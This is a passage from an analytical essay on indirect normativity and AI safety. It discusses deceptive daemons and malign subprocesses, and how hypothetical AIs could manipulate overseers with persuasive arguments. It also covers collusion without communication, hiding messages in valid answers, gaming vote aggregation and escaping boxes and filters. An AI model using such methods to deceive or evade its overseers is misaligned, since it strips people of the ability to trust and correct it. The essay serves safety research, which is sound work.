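The order of events matters even if the number is the same. If the deliberators finish the rule and stop thinking before anything evaluates the agent's choices, the agent has only the rule to exploit, whereas if they are still at work, it can try to exploit them too. But if they stop first, nobody remains to notice a mistake in the rule. This is a serious disadvantage because a powerful agent will look for conduct that scores well for reasons the deliberators never intended.

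The participant who doubted the line also thought the agent's possible influence on people who model it was a strong argument against indirect normativity, whatever the simulated people are meant to output.

The researcher scores the agent at 0.9 for protecting people and 0.1 for seizing everything. The agent could instead adopt a policy of seizing everything and, whenever she simulates it, presenting an argument designed to make her give a score of 1. If the argument works with probability q, the expected score is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.1, or 0.1 + 0.9q. This is higher than 0.9 only if q is greater than 8/9, so the agent has to be about 89% sure that it can persuade her. An agent with a detailed model of her brain might be that confident. If she never runs the agent, she never hears the argument, so q is zero and protecting people scores higher.

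This works only if she also avoids predicting the agent in detail, since she could work out its argument herself and find it convincing. A crude model is safer. If she assumes only that the agent will choose whatever scores highest, her expectations will be the same whether or not it has prepared an argument for her, so it gains nothing by preparing one. But a crude model also makes her scoring less precise, because she can no longer respond to the particular way the agent reasons.

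A ban on running the agent is hard to enforce automatically. The computer can block an exact copy of the agent's code, but by Rice's theorem no general test can tell whether a differently written program behaves the same way. An accurate simulation of Earth that continued past the agent's launch would also contain the agent, so the ban would have to cover such simulations. Other simulated civilisations could still build dangerous AIs.

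Christiano's opponent thought designers should avoid overengineering the initial program, because its role is to do basic philosophical research that nobody yet understands how to do. They should instead focus on safeguards that encourage good research and prevent unfriendly AI from arising inside. A rule that the deliberators understand and enforce themselves fits that approach, and they could recognise some disguised cases that a fixed test would miss. But the rule would offer little protection once someone had manipulated them into abandoning it.

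### Whether the smallest circuit is safe

If designers can't ban searches, they might change which program a search selects. In *Open question*, Christiano asks whether the smallest boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon. A boolean circuit is a loop-free network of simple logic gates. Its size depends on both how much computation it does and how complicated its design is. A short program that runs for a very long time usually corresponds to an enormous circuit, so the short, wasteful optimisers in Hubinger's argument would lose their advantage.

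Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit would be safe. Suppose a daemon uses some of its gates to work out whether it should predict well, and concludes that it should. A circuit that predicted well without this reasoning would be smaller, and it would have no step at which it could decide to stop. But he could not prove his suspicion. One obstacle was that the daemon's parts might be so tangled, or even cryptographically obfuscated, that no efficient procedure could construct the smaller circuit from the daemon.

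Hubinger answers that the smallest circuit may be dangerous because of what it learns. He assumes that, for some set of natural tasks, the smallest circuit that performs well first uses machine learning to find a good policy and then follows that policy. He also assumes that on at least one of these tasks, the learning produces a deceptive policy. He then combines the whole set into a single task that starts in one of the original tasks, chosen at random. The smallest circuit for the combined task is the same circuit as before, so it too will sometimes behave deceptively. The circuit has no hostile aim when it starts, but it can learn a deceptive policy because the smallest procedure for finding a policy need not find the smallest policy.

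The formal part of this argument shows only that a question about a set of tasks is equivalent to a question about one combined task. One commentator pointed out that the proof uses no facts about deception, so it would work equally well for any other property. It also never uses the assumption that the circuit performs a search. Whether small circuits learn dangerous policies depends on Hubinger's assumptions.

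Another critic disputed the assumption about learning, arguing that people train a program to recognise images because they can't write down a direct solution, which would run faster. The critic said the pressure that removes unnecessary reasoning about deception should remove unnecessary learning too. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. A table of answers would be huge, while a method that repeatedly steps downhill works for every such function. The critic agreed that a table would not be best with unlimited possible inputs, but still expected a combination of good direct methods to beat learning.

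Another counterexample requires no learning. Suppose a circuit has to predict what a person would say after n steps of thought, where n can be any number up to 100. An accurate circuit simulates all 100 steps and has extra gates to pick out the answer at step n. A smaller circuit omits those gates and always gives the answer after step 100. The smaller circuit passes the test if the person deliberately keeps the same answer from step n onward on every question that might be in the test. On a later question, he can use the additional steps to change his answer. The simulated person is then the adversary, much as an impostor selected in the researcher's place would be.

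Choosing the smallest circuit could still be useful. The researcher's computer could find it by exhaustive search, which nobody in the real world can do for large circuits. The rule may well make her safer with narrow tools, such as a translator for one pair of languages, where the smallest circuit probably uses a direct method. Hubinger's argument is most worrying for a much broader task, such as advising on every question in ethics, because the smallest circuit for that task is more likely to be one that learns.

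### Overseeing a search instead of banning it

Christiano's 2019 work on universality instead allows the deliberators to run powerful processes, as long as an overseer knows everything those processes know. If a malign subprocess plans to deceive the deliberators, the overseer knows about the plan and can stop it.

An overseer can be more intelligent than an agent and still lack this knowledge. In the newsletter's example, such an overseer rewards an agent for writing original fiction. The agent copies from a book the overseer hasn't read, and the overseer misses the plagiarism because it can't search every book. A universal overseer would know which book the agent had used, because it would know what the agent knows.

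*Towards formalizing universality* describes the goal as a question-answering system A that is better informed than any particular simpler computation C. Asking C what it believes would not be enough, because C might hide its beliefs. The definition therefore considers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to C, including ways that look at its code and memory. It then requires an observer to trust A's beliefs over the ones ascribed to C. In symbols, with E for the observer's expectation and A(X) for A's estimate of some quantity X,

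E[X | information about A and C] = E[A(X) | information about A and C].

Suppose X is the chance that a plan is safe, and the observer learns that C estimates it at 90% and A at 20%. If A is universal, the observer should adopt A's estimate, even knowing C's. This condition depends on who the observer is. When it holds, that observer has no reason to expect C to outwit A, though this does not guarantee that C will fail.

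In "Universality and consequentialism within HCH", Christiano applies this idea to malign subprocesses that arise among the people in HCH. As Shah summarises it, the design has two functions that call each other, Filtered-HCH and Filter. Filtered-HCH answers questions as HCH does, with help from further calls to itself, but sends the record of its work to Filter before releasing an answer. Filter calls Filtered-HCH to find the best argument that the record contains something harmful, then to judge whether that argument is right. It runs this check three times and takes a majority vote. If the vote goes against the record, Filtered-HCH returns an error symbol instead of an answer.

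This estimate assumes that failures are random and independent. Let ε be the chance that an ordinary HCH computation turns malign. If the filtered version needs k times as much computation, each check has a chance of about kε of turning malign. A harmful answer gets through only if at least two of the three checks fail, which has a probability of about 3(kε)². With ε at one in a million and k at 100, this is about 3 in 100 million, roughly thirty times lower than without the filter. With k at 1,000, it is about 3 in a million, which is worse than having no filter.

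However, some inputs may make failure very likely every time. If an argument can corrupt nearly anyone who reads it, all three checks may fail together. As Shah understands it, Christiano hopes that the people at the base of HCH remain trustworthy, so only a small part of the computation can be malign. A Filtered-HCH instance too small to run the malign process might then be able to detect it. Shah says he does not understand this post well and would like a more concrete example of how a malign process could arise on top of HCH.

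Nobody has shown that HCH is universal. Some kinds of reasoning might work even though no team of humans, however large, could understand them. Even if HCH were universal, some dangers would remain. An agent that will turn hostile when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 may not know this about itself, so an overseer who knows everything the agent knows could miss it too. Christiano proposes looking inside the agent for situations in which it would behave unacceptably, with the help of an adversary that can describe such situations without producing them. For example, the adversary could ask what the agent would do if someone had factored RSA-2048, without having to factor it.

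Hubinger raised the related concern that a search for ways to betray the overseer might leave its results in a neural network that works like a lookup table. The network could count as honest because nobody would ascribe beliefs to a table. The overseer therefore has to understand the whole training process. In the researcher's room, that means overseeing the search for an ethics adviser from the beginning, including the candidates it rejected. The search also needs limits, because no fixed overseer can understand every program that an unbounded computer could run.

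## Several independent deliberations checked against one another

Limits, bans and oversight are all meant to keep one deliberation safe. Designers could also define several deliberations, accept that some will go wrong, and rely on the good ones to outnumber the bad. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* makes a similar suggestion for a different reason. It proposes simulating many people, possibly everyone, and looking for some sort of consensus, because the choice of whose brain to simulate would be extremely controversial.

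### What can differ between runs

A deterministic computation gives the same answer every time, so the designers have to change something between runs. The smallest change is a new random seed, the number that determines every chance event in the simulation. This helps if the researcher's search found a hostile program by bad luck, but not if every search of that kind finds the same program first.

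The designers could also reword the starting question or change the environment, for example by giving one researcher a library and another a few colleagues. This protects against a flaw in one wording or environment. Scanning different people protects against more, because an argument that corrupts one person may not persuade another. But disagreement is then harder to interpret, since two people may reach different answers only because their values differ.

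Finally, each run could use a different prior to identify its person from the scan data. If all the runs share a prior, hostile simulators who exploit it can enter every run at once.

The runs share some sources of error however the designers vary them. The designers write all the definitions, so a mistake in their theory affects every run. All the deliberators are human and share human weaknesses. All the runs also face the same outer agent, which can look for a single policy that would persuade every researcher who models it.

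### Why a shared cause sets a floor

Suppose there are five runs, each with a 10% chance of hijacking, and the majority decides. Hijackers then need at least three runs. If the failures are independent, the probability of this is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or 0.86%. Now suppose that half of the 10% comes from a shared cause that strikes all five runs together. With probability 0.05 every run fails. Otherwise each run fails independently with probability 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, which keeps its total risk at 10%. The chance of a hijacked majority is now 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0013, or about 5.1%.

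| Number of runs | Hijacked majority, independent failures | Hijacked majority, half the risk shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 5.1% |
| 25 | about 1 in 6 million | 5.0% |

Adding runs can't bring the last column below 5%. If the designers reduced the shared part from 5% to 1% while each run's total risk stayed at 10%, five runs would fail only about 1.6% of the time. Finding and removing what the runs have in common therefore helps much more than adding runs.

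The same problem affects Condorcet's jury theorem, according to which a large enough group of independent and fairly reliable voters is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) object that real voters notoriously violate the independence assumption. They prove a replacement theorem in which large crowds do better than small groups but remain fallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* also describes results in which the best group size is finite and may be small.

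A shared weakness is less serious if it affects only some of the runs. Suppose every researcher comes across the same misleading argument and falls for it with probability r, while 10% of the runs fail for unrelated reasons. The share of honest runs is then 0.9 × (1 − r). If r is below about 44%, this share is above half, and with enough runs the majority would almost certainly be honest. Designers therefore have a reason to vary people and environments even when they can't remove the weakness.

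A shared cause of failure also makes agreement less reassuring. Suppose honest runs always agree with one another, hijacked runs do too, and all five runs give the same answer. If failures are independent, the chance that this answer comes from hijackers is about 1 in 59,000. If half the risk is shared, the chance is about 6.5%, not much better than the 10% for a single run.

### Ways of combining the answers

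Majority voting suits yes-or-no questions but not the single number that Christiano's construction outputs, because two honest researchers who think for centuries will hardly ever report exactly the same figure. With three or more options, majority preferences can also form a cycle. If one run ranks three plans A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two of the three runs prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

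Requiring unanimity makes hijacking hardest because one honest run can block it, but it also lets one hijacked run block an honest answer. If five independent runs each have a 10% risk of being hijacked, there is a 41% chance that at least one is, so the design would often produce no answer.

The median works better for numbers. As long as fewer than half the runs are hijacked, the median score for a plan lies between the lowest and highest honest scores. But the median doesn't reflect how strong the objections to a plan are. Suppose six of ten honest runs give a plan 0.6 and the other four give it 0, while all ten give a second plan 0.55. The first plan has the higher median, although four runs gave it the lowest possible score.

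Averaging does take strength of feeling into account, which also gives a hijacker an opening. Suppose nine honest runs are nearly indifferent between plans A and B, and a tenth, hijacked run exaggerates its preference as much as the scale allows:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each of nine honest runs | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| One hijacked run | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.459 | 0.550 |
| Median | 0.51 | 0.50 |

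Plan B has the higher average score even though nine of the ten runs prefer A. The hijacked run can decide the outcome unless the honest runs favour A by more than 1/9, or about 0.11, on average. Smaller gaps could be common. Honest researchers might reserve low scores for catastrophes and give every decent future between 0.95 and 1, which would let the hijacked run choose among those futures. The loss is at most 0.11 by the honest runs' own scores, but the real loss could be larger. The outer agent would search an enormous range of plans, and some may score well only because the honest researchers have overlooked something. Scores also need fixed bounds, or a hijacked run could report a trillion and outweigh all the others.

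Bargaining treats the runs as parties to a deal. Nash bargaining, the standard version, chooses the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal. Suppose nine honest runs want to devote all the world's resources to one purpose and a hijacked run wants them for another. If x is the honest runs' share and a failed deal gives everyone nothing, the product is x⁹ × (1 − x), which is highest at x = 0.9. The hijacker gets a tenth of everything, whereas averaging would give it nothing. That loss might be tolerable if the hijacker merely wastes its share, but not if it uses the resources to cause suffering. The hijacker could also improve its terms by pretending it would be content with no deal. In the nearly indifferent case above, Nash bargaining chooses plan B, just as averaging does. QACI, a later design by Leake, combines its runs by averaging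 or by a rule called Rose bargaining.

The outcome of bargaining also depends on which options are available. An efficient bargain generally amounts to maximising some weighted sum of the parties' utilities, but weights that give a fair deal over the options the deliberators considered may not do so over the far larger set available to a superintelligent outer agent.

### Letting the deliberators confer

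In October 2016 Christiano proposed *reliability amplification*, a way of combining agents that usually behave well into a group that behaves well more reliably. He needed it because he also wanted to build strong agents out of many weak ones. If ten agents each have a 1% chance of failing and any failure ruins the joint result, the result fails almost 10% of the time.

He models an unreliable agent as benign with probability 1 − ε and an adversary with probability ε. He wants to build a group whose chance of acting as an adversary is much smaller than ε. Three independently drawn agents talk, and each proposes an action. Each then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the group chooses at random among those with the most approvals.

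If ε is 10%, the chance of two or more adversaries is 2.8%, and Christiano counts those cases as failures. The chance of exactly one adversary is 24.3%. If the two benign agents can't tell good proposals from bad, the adversary's proposal wins about a third of the time, and the group is no more reliable than a single agent. If they can limit that to one time in ten, the group's failure rate falls to about 5.2%. Repeating the procedure could reduce it further.

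Ordinary computers use a simpler form of this idea, running a calculation three times and taking the majority result, which works because a calculation has one correct answer. Christiano gives the example of an agent that picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If agents with different good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, no voting scheme can reduce the error rate below 1%. To do better, the agents need to talk until they settle on a common answer, but this also lets a hijacked deliberator influence the others.

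Voting can be less reliable when a deliberation is long. Suppose three researchers each have a different hundred-year plan and vote on the first step. Once they take the first step of one plan, only the researcher who made it may know how to continue, so the other two can't take over if she fails. Christiano proposes that the agents develop a shared plan that any of them could continue. Voting separately on each step could also produce a sequence that none of them would have endorsed as a whole.

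The method requires agents of roughly equal ability. Two friendly humans arguing with a malicious superintelligence would probably lose, however sound the voting rule. Even if they blocked its proposal, it could steer them towards one of their own proposals that had a flaw they hadn't noticed. The method therefore protects much better against a researcher who has become resentful than against a malign subprocess smarter than all the other participants. It also assumes that a benign agent is benign on every input. Christiano treats questions that would corrupt almost any agent as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification.

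### Acting only where the leading models agree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a rule that lets one correct model restrain any number of hostile ones. A program, the imitator, learns to act as a particular person, the demonstrator, would. It cannot start over after a mistake, but at any step it can ask the demonstrator to choose the action.

The imitator begins with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and gives each a prior weight. Whenever the demonstrator chooses an action, models that assigned that action a higher probability gain weight relative to the others. At each step, the imitator ranks the models by their current weight. It keeps a model if the model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose. The imitator then takes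 each action with the lowest probability that any remaining model assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator.

Suppose three models remain and the choice is whether to approve a plan. They give approval probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, so their rejection probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The imitator uses the lowest probability for each action, so it approves with probability 0.3, rejects with probability 0.1, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability of 0.6. If the true model gave approval a probability of zero, the imitator would never approve the plan by itself, even if every other model gave approval a probability of one. A majority vote would approve the plan in that case.

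The guarantees depend on w, the prior weight of the true model. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model stays among the leading models forever, so setting α to a thousandth of w makes this at least 99.9% likely. Writing θ(t) for the probability of asking at step t and |A| for the number of available actions, Cohen and colleagues prove that

E[Σ θ(t)³] ≤ |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

Because the sum is finite, the probability of asking shrinks towards zero, although the questions may never stop. As long as the true model remains among the leaders, the imitator's behaviour converges on the demonstrator's. Any event, including a disaster, that would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge is also unlikely with the imitator in charge, provided the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

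The bounds are very loose. With two actions, w = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000, the bound on questions is about 4.8 × 10¹⁹. That would let the imitator ask 10% of the time for nearly 5 × 10²² steps. The bound on disasters is weaker still. With these values, it is uninformative even for a single step unless the event's probability under the demonstrator is below roughly 10^(−1,600,000). Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case dependence on w is a weakness and don't know whether a better proof could remove it.

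Their toy example went much better. An imitator with about half a million models learned to choose restaurants for a travel agent's three fussy clients. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever left. This is encouraging, but the models were simple and none was deceptive.

The theory also requires the true model to be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues consider unrealistic in many settings. In addition, the designers must estimate w well enough to choose α, and the researchers can offer no general guidance on making that estimate.

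### How many questions a hostile model can force

In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post that announced the result, one participant thought the method might help to simulate HCH faithfully but doubted that it could do so with an acceptable number of questions. If there are N models, only one of them correct, and a different hostile model disagrees with the rest at each step, the imitator might have to ask N times to eliminate the hostile ones. For a model of a human, the participant thought w was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴), which would make a method hopeless if the number of questions it needs is proportional to 1/w.

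Cohen replied that most wrong models would fail quickly. If each answer eliminates half of the remaining weight, the number of answers needed at first grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. Later, it depends on how much weight hostile models have compared with the true one.

Another participant sketched an algorithm for the simplest case, with two possible actions and models that make definite predictions. It assumes that hostile models have a total prior weight of at most ε and that the true model has a weight of at least δ. The program takes an action if all surviving models predict it, or if the models that predict it outweigh the others by more than ε, because hostile models alone can't account for a gap that large. Otherwise it asks a question, and the total number of questions is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

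The participants disagreed about the size of ε/δ. The sceptic thought there was a significant chance that it was 2¹⁰⁰ or more, since a difference of 100 bits would be unsurprising between models a trillion bits long. A ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ would mean about 10³⁰ questions, more than any person could answer. Cohen's best guess was that the honest model would be shorter because a hostile one has to contain it, which is similar to Christiano's guess about the smallest circuit. The sceptic answered that a program can be shorter than the parts it computes, since it can generate a long program and run it. If Cohen were right, choosing the shortest model might be enough.

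### When there is nobody to ask

The demonstrator's answer gets the imitator past a difficult step and counts against the models that were wrong, so a hostile model can't keep objecting without losing influence. A sealed goal computation has no demonstrator. Asking the simulated researcher instead would be circular if the models disagree about what she is like, because each model's answer would come from its own version of her.

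The designers could collect answers from the real researcher before launch and write them into the definition. Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar period of initial training to raise the true model's weight. These answers would help exclude poor models of the researcher, but nobody could ask her in advance about the arguments she will face after nine hundred years of thought. Like an impostor that matches the scan, a hostile model could match all her recorded answers and deviate only after the record ends.

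The outer agent could ask living people new questions. Their answers would then be an input to the goal computation, so the agent would have a reason to influence what they say.

The computation could instead fall back on a fixed response, such as doing nothing, whenever the models disagree. A hostile model could then stall the deliberation indefinitely, because no answer would reduce its weight. In the forum discussion, the sceptic also asked whether waiting is safe if all the honest systems might stop at the same moment. Doing nothing is a reasonable default if someone will eventually fix the problem, but a sealed computation has nobody to do that.

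Another option, which avoids asking, is to give each plan the lowest score that any run gives it. Suppose the honest runs score plan P at 0.9 and plan Q at 0.6, while a hijacked run scores P at 0 and Q at 1. Q wins because its lowest score is 0.6 and P's is 0. The hijacker can't impose a plan that the honest runs score at zero, but it can make the outer agent choose its favorite among the plans they merely tolerate. This method seems useful for preventing catastrophe but poor for finding the best answer.

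### Honest deliberations that disagree

All these methods work best if honest deliberators reach similar conclusions. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* points out that philosophers still disagree about whether ethics should centre on character, duties or consequences. Five honest researchers could reach five different answers if centuries of thought magnify small differences between them.

Requiring agreement can then make hijacking more influential. Suppose that half the risk is shared across five runs, and that U is 0 unless all five agree. As with a missed time limit, the outer agent then ignores the cases without an answer. All five runs are honest about 72% of the time, but if honest researchers agree in only 1% of those cases, the probability of honest agreement is about 0.7%. The probability that the shared cause produces agreement among hijackers is 5%, so the agent would give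 the hijackers about seven times as much weight as the researchers.

Requiring agreement can also screen out moral discoveries, which often begin with a minority. Suppose each of ten deliberations has a 20% chance of finding an important new argument. There is an 89% chance that at least one finds it, but only about a 0.6% chance that six or more do. The deliberations could exchange arguments before voting, so that a good argument found once could convince the rest, but a manipulative argument could spread the same way. Exchanging only short arguments, which each team examines before replying, would reduce this danger but not remove it.

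Designers could require a large majority only for rejecting plans and use a looser rule to choose among the rest. Honest researchers who disagree about the best future may still agree that a particular future would be terrible. This approach would leave more room for discovery, though the majority might still reject a plan that seemed terrible only because it was unfamiliar.

### Hijackers that never communicate

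Separating the runs prevents hostile processes from exchanging messages, but they might still coordinate. Suppose different processes have hijacked three of five runs. If each votes for its own goal, the other two runs may win by voting for the same goal. But if all three vote to divide the world equally among themselves, they have a majority, and each gets a third instead of nothing.

In the forum discussion, Cohen argued that hostile models would find it hard to cooperate in a related case. They could exhaust the demonstrator by each misbehaving at a different time, but a model that did so would sacrifice itself for the others. He compared this to fruit on public trees, where people who wait for the fruit to ripen lose it to those who don't.

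One critic replied that there are also models inclined to cooperate, which could imitate the true model perfectly until they had pushed it out of the leading group, and then all defect together. Cohen answered that this shouldn't happen if α is low enough. Another participant suggested that hostile models might share some goals, so one facing a 99.9% chance of failure might prefer to let a similar model win. Cohen thought this would be uncommon, because a world arranged by one random hostile model would probably contain little that another valued.

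His argument is stronger for unrelated processes than for copies. If the same search produces the same malign subprocess in three runs, the copies already share an aim and don't need to bargain. The critic also expected AI models from the same basic training process to behave very similarly, and more so as they grow larger. Five researchers who each train an adviser by the same method may therefore get five advisers with the same hidden aim. Giving each run different tools and training methods would make this less likely.

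An unbounded computer further weakens the isolation between runs. The definition of the goal computation describes every run, so a subprocess that knew the definition could simulate the other runs, find out which were hijacked and predict how their hijackers would vote. A strict limit on the deliberators' computing power would rule out full simulations, but identical copies could still predict each other's votes without them.

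## Restrictions and checks on the output

The researcher's deliberation determines the outer agent's goal only through its output. Designers can therefore restrict that output without changing the deliberation, either by limiting the output's length or by discarding any output that fails a test.

### How much an output can carry

An output of n bits selects one of 2^n possibilities. These are rough sizes for five kinds of output, at eight bits per character of text:

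| Output | Bits | Possible outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A score from 0 to 1 with three decimal places | about 10 | 1,001 |
| A choice from a list of a million plans | about 20 | 1 million |
| A text of 200 characters | 1,600 | about 10^481 |
| A utility function that gives such a score to each of 1,000 plans | about 10,000 | about 10^3,000 |
| A program of one megabyte | 8 million | about 10^2,400,000 |

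Ten bits are too few to hold a persuasive argument or a sizable hostile program. Designers can also consider every possible ten-bit output before launch. Christiano relied on this kind of check in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), where a hostile AI may send only a single bit. People who have thought through everything the AI can do can be fairly sure it won't surprise them. At a minute per output, one person could work through all 1,001 scores in about 17 hours, but working through all 30-bit outputs would take about 2,000 years.

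However, a short output doesn't prevent a malign subprocess from choosing among the permitted options. If the researcher has to answer yes or no to whether people should go on governing themselves, the subprocess needs to control only one bit. Designers could permit only options they would find tolerable, but then the deliberators couldn't recommend anything the designers hadn't already thought of, however much they learned in nine hundred years.

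In Christiano's 2012 construction, even a one-bit output can impose an elaborate goal, because U depends on what the outer agent does. A hijacker could make U equal 1 if the agent turns the Earth into a particular kind of machine, and 0 otherwise. If the agent has 1,000 possible policies, there are 2^1,000 ways to assign a 0 or a 1 to each, and the hijacker can use any of them. The agent infers the hijacker's rule from the definition of the computation, so the rule doesn't have to fit in the output. Limiting the output's length restricts the hijacker's demands only if the output doesn't depend on the agent, as with a fixed choice from a list.

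If someone physically runs the program, its running time can also carry information. Christiano's filter therefore accepts messages only during a fixed period, such as the first ten minutes, and always reports exactly when that period ends.

### Type checks, proof checks and inspection

A type check confirms that an output has the right form. For example, it might accept any number from 0 to 1 with three decimal places and replace everything else with 0. This catches accidents and outsized scores, but a hijacker who knows the format can easily match it. QACI goes further by using signatures and evaluating answers as mathematics.

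A proof check can verify a property of the output's content. The deliberators output a program with a proof that it has the property, and a simple checker confirms that each line of the proof follows from earlier lines or from the axioms. A valid proof establishes the property even if a hijacker wrote it. The checking work grows roughly in proportion to the proof's length, whereas a blind search for a proof of n bits has 2^n candidates. No general test can determine how every program behaves, but a proof can show how one particular program behaves because its author supplies the reasoning.

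The difficulty is stating what to prove. In the discussion of his *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), Christiano said the real issue was whether anyone had a formal language expressive enough to describe a friendly AI. He admitted that this might be as hard as the original problem, although he expected certifying a friendly AI to be significantly easier than finding one.

One critic thought it very unlikely that people would ever be able to prove that an AI built by a hostile superintelligence was friendly before they could build a friendly one themselves. The proof techniques the critic had in mind only preserve the good intentions of trusted programmers while an AI modifies itself. Such a proof could show that a program came from a trusted starting program through approved changes. That would protect the deliberators against gradual corruption of their software, but they would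 still need a starting program they could trust.

People can inspect outputs that no formal test covers. A participant in the same discussion suggested having the AI write a textbook, with exercises, on how to build a friendly AI, so that researchers would understand the method before using it. Several generations of researchers could each write a new textbook for the next, in the hope that rewriting would remove any fragile manipulation. Christiano replied that a textbook capable of hijacking its readers could also make them write an equally destructive one. Another participant doubted that any printed text could reliably take over a mind, but agreed that readers couldn't trust the methods it taught. A gap in the argument might lead them to build the wrong AI, and a superintelligence would be very good at hiding it.

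Inspecting the output also requires someone to run the goal computation, since nobody can read an output that has been defined but not computed. If living people read it, the outer agent has a reason to influence them.

### Running an untrusted program under encryption

Christiano's cryptographic box runs a dangerous program without letting it affect its surroundings, and releases the program's answer only if it passes an automatic test. The box uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The results are also encrypted, so only someone with the secret key can read them. Craig Gentry presented the method in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* (2010) as a way to have someone else process data without giving them access to it.

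In Christiano's example, the program is a self-improving AI called Hal, and the task is to design a friendly AI. The operators encrypt Hal, run it for a set time and then delete it. They apply the test to Hal's encrypted output and decrypt one bit, which shows whether the output passed. They stop if it failed, and otherwise run the new AI under encryption and decrypt only the message it produces.

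As long as Hal can't obtain the secret key, it can't have any computationally detectable effect on the world. If it had one, an observer could tell Hal's encrypted run from a harmless program's, which would break the encryption. Christiano notes that computations involving the key might leak it through radiation, so the operators need to run them far from Hal. He considered the test the weak point of the scheme, rather than the quarantine.

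The encryption also greatly increases the computation needed. *FHE Can't Save Us* (2024) puts the increase at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times the normal amount and concludes that this makes the box infeasible for advanced AI. *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026) proposes secure multi-party computation instead, which splits a calculation among several parties so that none of them sees all of it. The post argues that this method is orders of magnitude faster and doesn't depend on assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. The method requires that the parties not pool what they know.

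The researcher needs neither method inside her room. The computer T is a mathematical object, so a program running on it gives off no heat or radiation and can affect only what T's definition allows. She can isolate an adviser completely by not reading its output, but she has no test for when reading it is safe.

### Why the filter needs a checkable question

Suppose a user asks a boxed adviser for the two prime factors of a large number. A filter checks that both factors are prime and that their product is the original number, then releases them in increasing order. Only one answer can pass, so the adviser controls only whether the user receives it.

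Many questions have more than one correct answer, and the adviser gains some influence by choosing which one to give. Christiano warns that a valid proof of a famous conjecture could also contain an encoded threat, and that a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies could also be a destructive AI. If an answer has n bits and a random answer passes the test with probability 2^(−k), about 2^(n−k) answers pass, so the adviser can send a message of n − k bits by choosing among them.

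Christiano tried to remove this choice by asking a series of AIs for one bit each. The filter would report only whether an AI had found a proof one bit long, then two bits long, and so on until an AI succeeded. Further questions would determine the proof's bits in order. The result would be the shortest proof the AIs could find, and the first alphabetically among proofs of that length, so no AI would have picked it. Simple versions need about two questions per bit, but Christiano thought a cleverer one could extract a trillion-bit proof with about 80 questions.

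The scheme relied on each AI caring more about avoiding punishment than about anything it could gain by lying. Commenters objected that the AIs could predict one another and coordinate without communicating. For example, they could all deny finding a proof until the question allowed one that carried a harmful message. Christiano first defended the scheme, then added a note that it didn't work at all.

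With an unbounded computer, the researcher can avoid this problem by checking every possible proof in order of length and stopping at the first valid one. No adviser takes part, so nobody can lie to her. The result may still be unsafe if most correct answers are dangerous. In Christiano's example, almost all cures for cancer might also wipe out humanity.

The question "What is good?" has no comparable test. The designers could require the answer to agree with 1,000 yes-or-no moral judgments they already trust. Suppose a random essay has only a 2^(−1,000) chance of passing. An essay of 10,000 characters has 80,000 bits, so a hostile adviser would still have 79,000 bits of freedom. It could agree with the designers on every case they had considered and choose its own answers to the rest. A test that settled the remaining cases would already contain the answer the deliberators were supposed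 to find.

### Keeping harmful messages away from people

The deliberators also read outputs from within the goal computation, such as an adviser's report or a colleague's argument. Voting gives little protection against a message that would corrupt almost anyone, so in 2016 Christiano proposed *security amplification*, combining people or AI systems into a group that is harder to corrupt than any of its members. It addresses attacks, which are inputs that make someone stop cooperating honestly.

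His proposed method, meta-execution, divides a message so that nobody has to read all of it. Suppose reading a certain four-word phrase would corrupt anyone. Four copies of a person could each receive one word and answer questions about it, while other copies combine their answers into an account of what the phrase means. The copies can also vary their wording at random, which makes it harder for an attacker to predict what any of them will read.

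Arguments are harder because someone has to judge whether they are convincing. The group could check each step separately, then check a description of how it reached its verdict. An attack would have to pass every such check. Christiano could not rule out a bad argument that would pass them all, but he found it hard to construct one and wasn't sure that people would be wrong to accept it. He later said that meta-execution can't work on its own, although he still thought the general approach was plausible.

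*Universality and security amplification*, his follow-up, tries to make the idea more precise. Imagine drawing questions at random by methods that aren't deliberately malicious. The complexity of a question Q is

k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q),

where μ(Q) is the probability of drawing Q. A question that comes up once in a million draws has a complexity of about 20 bits. If the simplest attack is more complex than the simplest questions the group needs, the group can try to break every dangerous question into safe ones.

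This works only if the subquestions are simpler than the original question. Christiano has half of the draws pick a question and then pick one of the N subquestions that arise in answering it. A subquestion's probability is then at least the combined probability of all the questions that lead to it, divided by 2N. It is simpler than the original question if the original accounts for less than 1/(2N) of that combined probability. For N = 16, this means the subquestion must leave out about five bits of information about where it came from. "When did this happen?" qualifies more easily than a subquestion that repeats most of the original, because it could come from many different questions. Christiano expected someone to find a better definition.

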